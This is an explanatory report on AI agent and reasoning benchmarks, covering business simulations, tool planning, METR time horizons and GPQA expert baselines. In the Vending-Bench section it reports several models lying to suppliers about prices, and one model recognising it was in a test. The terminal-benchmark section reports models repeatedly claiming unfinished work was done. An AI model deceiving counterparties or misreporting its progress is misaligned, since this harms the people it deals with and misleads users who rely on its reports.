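Dividing employees among several tasks is dangerous because it slows each one. Suppose that the eight employees together complete 32 units of work an hour and that a task needs 800 units within seven days. If they work only on that task, they finish in 25 hours, or just under three nine-hour working days. If they divide their time equally among four such tasks, each task advances at 8 units an hour and takes 100 hours, or about 11 working days, so the company misses all four deadlines.

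Sonnet then averaged about seven active tasks at once, with a peak of 16. Of its 17 failed tasks, seven would have succeeded with all eight employees assigned, three had employees poorly matched to the field, and two came from bad clients it had worked for before. It also stopped updating its notes, which still listed the company's cash as $152,000 when the balance was −$3,000.

He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. The harness may be partly responsible, because every model's instructions included the advice "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". Opus 4.6 adopted a one-task-at-a-time rule despite this advice, and averaged two active tasks. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a model identifies which of its instructions are bad for the company.

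Grok 4.20 identified its problems but didn't act on them. It wrote in its notes that the company had a month's cash left. With six days' cash left, it accepted a task from a client whose tasks it had never completed successfully.

### What the final balance measures

The final balance is a weak measure of planning, as Gemini 3 Flash's result shows. The model repeated the same four commands every turn throughout the year: accept a task, assign all eight employees, start the work, advance the clock. It accepted 12 tasks from bad clients and failed all of them, but completed enough others to nearly double its money. Sonnet understood the problem better but abandoned its good strategy, and it ended with about a quarter of Flash's balance.

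Differences in final balance also exaggerate differences in skill. Trust and reputation make later work more profitable, so a small early advantage can grow into a large one.

The simulator is deterministic, so the same actions on the same seed always have the same result. Luck still affects the results because the seed decides which tasks and clients the company gets, and the model's text is sampled randomly. One run per seed isn't enough to separate these two effects.

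Three runs are also too few to rank the leaders. One of Opus 4.6's runs ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged $1.53 million to bring its overall average to $1.27 million. Even if those two were identical, the standard error of the average would be about $260,000, more than four times its lead over GLM-5. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, rather than the usual 1.96. Here that is more than $1.1 million in each direction. Comparing the models seed by seed might reduce the error, but these results aren't enough to conclude that Opus 4.6 is better than GLM-5.

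The bankruptcy counts are just as uncertain for a single model, because one that would go bankrupt in 60% of runs still has a 6% chance of surviving three in a row. The difference between the top and bottom groups is more convincing, because the top three models survived all nine of their runs, while the bottom six went bankrupt in 12 of 18.

Rankings may also depend on the harness. When He and colleagues kept 30 turns of conversation instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's average final funds rose by 123% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%. GPT-5.4 did worse because it issued fewer commands per turn and completed far fewer tasks.

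No person played YC-Bench. He and colleagues compared the models with a script that always accepts the best-paid task and assigns everyone to it. The scores can show whether a model runs the company better than this script or another model, but not whether a million dollars would be a poor or an excellent result for a competent human manager.

### Vending-Bench 2 and its current leaders

*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' vending machine test, gives the model $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

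Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from late September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. A run cost $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol.

Astra leads Sol by $1,087, and the leaderboard gives the uncertainty of Astra's score as ±$1,074. If Sol's results vary about as much, the lead would not be statistically significant with six runs each. This holds even if ±$1,074 is the spread of single runs rather than a standard error, which would mean more uncertainty.

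The balance includes money that a model gained by lying, and the leaderboard doesn't show which models lied. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs also caught GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lying to suppliers, but never GPT-6 Astra, so a model can lead the leaderboard without lying.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, ranked only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Andon Labs said that the model recognized it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about it, including that each product had a set price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Contamination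 usually inflates scores, but this model did badly despite recognizing the test. Its suspicion may have contributed, although the report doesn't establish that.

The human figure for Vending-Bench 2 is a calculation, and no person earned that amount in the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, or $206 a day for 302 days. It concludes that even the best models achieve a small fraction of skilled human performance. Astra's balance is about a quarter of this theoretical target, but that can't show how the model compares with people. The original Vending-Bench chart had a human line, and Aigazine reports that the open model Kimi K2 Thinking finished above it. The line alone doesn't show how many people played or how long they had.

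Money can be an even worse measure when doing nothing costs little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and try to make a profit with real money. In early December 2026, every business listed showed a loss, but one with four sales had lost $177 and one with no sales had lost only $18. YC-Bench avoids this problem because payroll eventually bankrupts an idle company.

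### Six people in a football simulation

One management simulation, *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), did test people. It also had 15 models each run a fictional football club for 20 simulated years. The model buys players, negotiates contracts, picks teams and answers to a board that can fire it. The score combines the club's honours with the growth in its net worth and the value of its players.

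Six first-time players spent between 1.5 and 10 hours on the same task. Four failed to finish because the board fired them more often than the rules allow. The other two scored 74.6 and 60.0, the higher of which was about the same as the 13th-place model's score. Claude Fable 5 led the models with an average of 90.9.

This shows that the leading models manage the club better than most beginners did on a first attempt, but six people are a small sample, and experienced players might do much better. As an upper reference point, Wang and colleagues also provide a script that can see facts hidden from the players, such as each footballer's true ability. The script scored 95.5, and Fable 5 reached about 95% of that score without the hidden information.

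The study also supports using long runs and many seeds. On one seed, the ranking after five years barely correlated with the final one (0.19). DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. Four of the models' scores differed by more than 20 points between seeds.

### Choosing among 1,665 tools

A management simulation tests many abilities at once. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on one of them, working out a sequence of steps when there are too many tools to read through. It has 1,665 tools and 327 questions about a fictional retailer's records. Each tool takes some pieces of information and returns others. For example, one could take the names of a product and a shop and return whether the product is in stock there.

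The model has to search for tools because it isn't given the full list. It describes the information it has, the information it needs, or both, and the search returns up to 30 tools. To look up a customer's refund, it might need one tool to find the order number and then another to find refunds by order. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and the model has up to 100 turns. The score is the share of questions with a correct final answer, and the harness checks that the answer came from a valid tool call.

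Gemini 3.1 Pro led the ten models with 77.1%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash with 63.1% and GPT-5.4 with 51.9%. With 327 questions, the standard error of the top score is about 2.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models rank very differently in YC-Bench, where GPT-5.4 ended with over a million dollars and Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in two of three runs. Gemini never wrote in its scratchpad. PlanBench-XL's questions take about 25 turns on average, so models have much less to remember. Success at finding a route to an answer seems to be weak evidence that a model can run a company for a year.

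In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures on PlanBench-XL, the model obtained something useful, then made a call that didn't help and never made progress again. For 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the model had already found a tool that would have helped. It tended to choose tools from its most recent searches, even when a tool it had found earlier was better.

Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the necessary tools with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score dropped to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that was the longest route. Silent failures lowered scores the most. When a tool returns an error message, the model can see that it should look elsewhere, but when a tool gives the status of a refund as "tuna", the model has to notice for itself that something is wrong. Telling models to continue after a wrong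 answer, up to five times, usually raised scores by less than 5 points.

Every question has a known solution, so 77% is the share of solvable questions that the model answered correctly. The main results include no human baseline, so we can't tell whether a shop employee with the same search tool would have answered more or fewer.

### Partial credit over three hours

Pass-or-fail grading gives the same score to a run that fails at the last step and one that never gets started. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit instead. The benchmark has 77 tasks in 13 domains, including climate science, computer security and games. The model types commands at a terminal and has three hours per task. A verifier scores its progress from 0 to 1 every 30 minutes.

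In 30 of the tasks, the model must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of existing scientific or engineering software. It gets six examples of what the software does, and the verifier tests its program on three hidden examples. The 15 models average 0.22 on these tasks with pass-or-fail grading and 0.65 with partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average over the 77 tasks, 0.69, and scored at least 0.95 on 37 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 0.67 and reached 0.95 on 32 tasks. Kimi K3 had the third-highest number of tasks at that level, with 17. The top two models are so close that their order depends on which tasks are included. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.93 on the 30 software reconstruction tasks, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but was slightly behind on the other 47.

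The meaning of a partial score depends on how the designers divide up a task. In one task, the model plays chess against a far stronger program, and its score depends on how long it survives, so it could keep improving by losing more slowly. A score of 0.65 on a programming task also does not mean that the model has done 65% of the work, because the remaining part may be the hardest.

Partial credit shows that many failed runs were still making progress. The average score over all runs rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 after three hours. For every model, the runs that never succeeded had a higher average score at the end than after one hour. But 65 runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier gains.

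Most of the money went on the last hour:

| Hour of the run | Share of spending | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% |
| Second | 31% | 21% |
| Third | 51% | 21% |

Later steps cost more because the harness sends the model a longer history each time. These cost estimates exclude the discounts providers often give for repeated text, so they overstate the increase. For each model, between 83% and 99% of the cost came from tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost about $397 per task, compared with $68 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the extra progress is worth paying for depends on whether someone can use unfinished work.

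The time limit also favors models that are served quickly. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for MiniMax M3. Hy4 needed relatively few steps to solve a task but often solved it late. With a one-hour limit, it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

The harness also checks the work whenever a model says it has finished, and lets the model continue if the work fails. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra said it had finished 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. A user without a verifier would have received the unfinished work at the first claim, so the benchmark's success rates are probably higher than such a user would see.

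Li and colleagues report no human baseline. They label a task "hard" if the models' average score is below 0.5, so the label reflects difficulty for current models. The three-hour limit doesn't indicate how long the work would take a person, which is how METR's time horizon measures difficulty.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

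## METR's time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

METR, a research nonprofit, rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long they take skilled people. Its main measure of a model is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. For the best public models, this rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

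The chart of these horizons is some of the best-known evidence about the speed of AI progress. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped start public advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Critics have questioned nearly every step of the method, and METR found some of the problems itself.

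### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new, shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.

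The human testers are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times (the nth root of the product of n times), which gives a very slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average would. For times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. If there are no usable human times, an expert estimates how long the task would take.

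Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR's software fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The slope b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The software chooses the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are variants of one another, so each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

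With a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8 and the exponential equals 1/4. Then log2 t = log2 8 − ln(4)/0.6 = 3 − 2.31 = 0.69, so t is 2^0.69, or about 1.6 hours. A user who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can therefore rely on it only for tasks about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon of 8 hours.

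The difference can be larger. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 11, which implies a slope of about 0.4. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% success rate can mean that a model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the others. Retrying would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

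A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model runs. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up less and often write the code in one go. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide up the work. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

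### From 170 tasks to horizons of 27 hours

The first suite had 170 tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the leading models' time horizon on it doubled about every seven months. But only 14 tasks took people 8 hours or more, so the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced it with a suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or badly scored. The new suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26.

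METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of them, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | First suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

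GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The new estimates mostly lie within the old intervals, but this is a weak check because the two suites share most of their tasks.

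METR also switched from its own harness to Inspect, the AISI's testing software. When it ran the old tasks in both, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, though o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates in the old harness.

Written reasoning also contributes to a model's time horizon. In the running-total test described earlier, models could carry out far more steps in a single answer when they wrote out their reasoning. A 2026 LessWrong post, summarised in Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months*, therefore estimates separate horizons for models that answer without written reasoning.

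METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, and more open-ended ones. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 at the original doubling time of seven months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

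Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. This is only a rough check because the two endpoints come from different suites, but it also indicates faster growth than the original trend.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the scale

Estimates become less certain when a model nears the top of a suite, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

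To find the point at which success falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and its suite has few of these for Opus 4.6. Cotra notes that of 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. If a sample happens to leave out most of the tasks the model failed, the 50% point shifts to much longer tasks. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours extrapolates to more than twice the length of any task METR tested.

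A few tasks can also change the central estimate. In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated the horizons without the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its results on RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had never completed.

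This pattern could be a sign of contamination, but METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems other than those that make up RE-Bench. METR sees the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The 27-hour figure comes from November's harder tasks, so the warning doesn't apply to it directly.

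Longer tasks are expensive to make. Getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Until such tasks exist, evaluators have to rely on other evidence. In September 2026, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one optimisation task, a speed contest in training a small language model.

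Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to interpret horizons near the limit. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original forecast, although the tasks had since become harder.

### How long the tasks really take people

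In the January 2026 suite, 29% of the human times are expert estimates. The METR research note compared such estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, which the note approximates as the average measured time. Individual human attempts were only somewhat closer, with 80% within a factor of three.

These errors tend to make the horizons of the best models too high. A disproportionate number of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there because someone overestimated them or a tester was unusually slow, so a model that solves them gets credit for more difficulty than it overcame.

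METR tried to estimate the size of this bias by adding further random errors to the task lengths, measuring how far the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to a suite with no errors. This suggested that the leading models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though any reduction from 0 to 60% was plausible. As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so large overestimates of the longest tasks can't entirely explain why recent horizons are so long.

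Excluding failed human attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

METR's times come from skilled testers who lack the background knowledge that an employee has about a project. METR says the times therefore probably overestimate how long the work would take an expert in their normal job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean a model can replace 27 hours of that employee's work, even in software.

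These problems affect the level of the horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours for a 12-hour horizon. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend holds up because, by the formula, if every human time is too short by a factor c, every horizon is too short by the same factor. On the logarithmic scale of METR's chart, this shifts all the points by the same distance, so the slope of the line stays the same. For example, a horizon that grows from 1 hour to 8 has doubled three times, and so has one that grows from 2.3 hours to 18.4.

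An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR assigned stronger testers to harder tasks. The harder tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

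### The shape of the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. This implies that a model with a horizon of many hours should almost never fail a task of a few minutes, but strong models occasionally do. Because the fitting method heavily penalises confident but wrong predictions, these failures flatten the whole curve.

In its March research note, METR demonstrates the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the short failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

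Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which flattened the curves further and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as high. METR answers concerns about the choice of curve by saying that most of these results lie inside the published intervals and that the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty. This is fair, but very different estimates can fit inside an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for every model, instead of estimating one for each.

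In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian modified that version by replacing log2 t in the formula with f(log2 t). The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces joined together, and it can rise at different rates in different places but never falls. They fitted its shape to data from 26 models on 228 tasks. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

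They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version did.

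On METR's chart, GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and the best models of early 2025 had horizons of about an hour. Much of this early growth was across the flat region, where a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's result therefore makes it harder to treat each doubling as an equal amount of progress, though they do not dispute that the estimated horizons have grown exponentially.

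Lewis's objection to percentage scores may also apply to hours, because 10 hours of human work isn't necessarily ten times as difficult for a model as one hour. If it isn't, the chart can't show whether progress is speeding up. The spline partly addresses this by using the data to estimate how hours convert to difficulty. But the suite had few tasks longer than 8 hours, so another flat region among them would be hard to detect.

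In METR's original paper, an exponential trend fitted the growth in time horizon much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, in which growth keeps accelerating. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped trend because it has seen no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off.

### Clean tasks and open-ended work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the results. Much real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people's opinions of the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how people share the chart, often with the suggestion that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

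METR says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. Later, METR found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The November 2026 update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But a 27-hour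 horizon measures performance on checkable tasks and can't be applied to tasks that are hard to score.

The way developers train models may partly explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. This is easiest when a program can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

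### Naam's argument from company data

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it. He compares the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time at each company with the 80% horizon that METR's trend implies for the same models. He finds that the implied horizon is 33 times as long as the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

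Naam's second comparison uses the most capable model on September 1, 2026, to which he assigns an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

Naam's "METR" numbers are extrapolations from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number, not METR measurements. The 26.7 hours seems much too high, because the longest horizon METR reported for a public model in November was about the same length at only 50% success. If the 80% horizon is between a fifth and an eleventh of that, as in the examples above, it is roughly 2.5 to 5.5 hours. This would still be 12 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times.

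OpenAI's own results are similar. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) describes coding agents as performing unevenly in AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If those are hours of human work, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest.

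Success varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). An average over such different tasks depends heavily on the share of each kind. The result agrees in direction with Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, in which no model met the standard for employees.

Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had sounded more optimistic. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two accounts are compatible, because the intern works under human direction, while the 46% refers to tasks that agents completed alone. A researcher who corrects an agent every hour can get several days' work out of it even if its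 time horizon is short.

For Google, Naam cites the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development has not accelerated significantly end to end, and that people remain involved although some parts are becoming automated. This supports Naam's general point about the difference between benchmarks and research, but it concerns the pace of research and doesn't confirm a horizon of nine minutes.

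In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections from critics, including that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data. The comparison with METR's November results supports the first of these. On the second, METR published a heavily redacted study that month suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam says that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't determine whether Anthropic is far ahead.

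The third objection is that some real requests may be impossible. Benchmark designers check that a task has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do, or that the available data don't allow. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests, but only 59% to succeed at half. Impossible tasks therefore reduce an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one, and Naam's largest ratios are all at 80%.

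METR has never said that its horizons apply to the everyday work of experienced employees, so a large difference in level doesn't show that its measurements are wrong. But the difference does mean that forecasters can't read the length of real research tasks directly off the chart.

Naam's claim about growth would be more damaging if it held. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. A doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth by a factor of about 2.2 over those four months. METR, by contrast, has found similar exponential trends in several domains, though the horizons differ in length. Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed, since OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, which can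 hold down the measured success rate even while ability grows.

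## GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam: graduate-level questions and expert baselines

Claims that a model performs "at PhD level" usually rest on exams with short answers, not on long tasks like METR's. The best known is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions on which leading models now score about 96%. The best models still miss nearly half of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a larger and harder exam from 2025. The highest possible score on both exams depends on whether the official answers are right, and any comparison with experts depends on who took the test.

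### Building GPQA

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Other specialists, who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field, then tried to answer them. So did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as one of its test sets.

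Blind guessing gives 25%. If someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4.

By this formula, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. These estimates are rough because people who don't know an answer can often rule out an option or two.

Diamond contains the questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. This rule removes many faulty questions, because an official answer that two specialists reach independently is probably right. But it also distorts the human scores, because they come from the same people whose answers determined which questions stayed in the set.

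Suppose that all the questions were equally hard and every specialist had a 65% chance on each. Two specialists would both be right on about 42% of the questions. They would score 100% on those questions, but new specialists would still score 65%. Selecting questions by the same answers used to calculate the score also makes the outsiders' score on Diamond too low. The rule selects questions that are hard for outsiders, not for specialists, although Diamond is often called the hardest part of GPQA.

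### Four expert scores

At least four expert scores are in circulation:

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with a PhD or studying for one | Full set | 65% |
| The same specialists, discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | Full set | 74% |
| The same specialists | Diamond | 81.3% |
| PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond | About 70% |

The 81.3% comes from LabIndex, a website that lists benchmark results. It conflicts with the usual description of Diamond as a set of questions that specialists all answered correctly, since their score would then be 100%. Diamond must include some questions that a specialist got wrong, perhaps ones where the specialist later acknowledged a clear mistake.

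OpenAI recruited its own experts in 2024 to compare them with o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 was the first model to beat them on Diamond. OpenAI's baseline is probably the fairest of the four, because these experts' answers played no part in choosing the questions. But the announcement doesn't say how many people took part, how long they had, what tools they could use or whether they answered only questions in their own field. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), another listing, gives 69.7% for "PhD-level experts" without saying who they were.

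o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question, about 7.6 points more than the experts. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the lead isn't statistically significant at the usual level.

The lead was also uneven across subjects, with o1 scoring 92.8% in physics but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so physics raised its average. OpenAI warned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD holder would be expected to solve. Four-option questions don't test whether someone can choose a research problem, design an experiment or notice that a result is wrong.

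Websites sometimes compare model scores with the wrong expert baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, but this figure comes from the full GPQA set. OpenAI's experts scored roughly 70% on Diamond, so using 65% instead adds about five points to every model's lead over experts.

### From 39% to 96%

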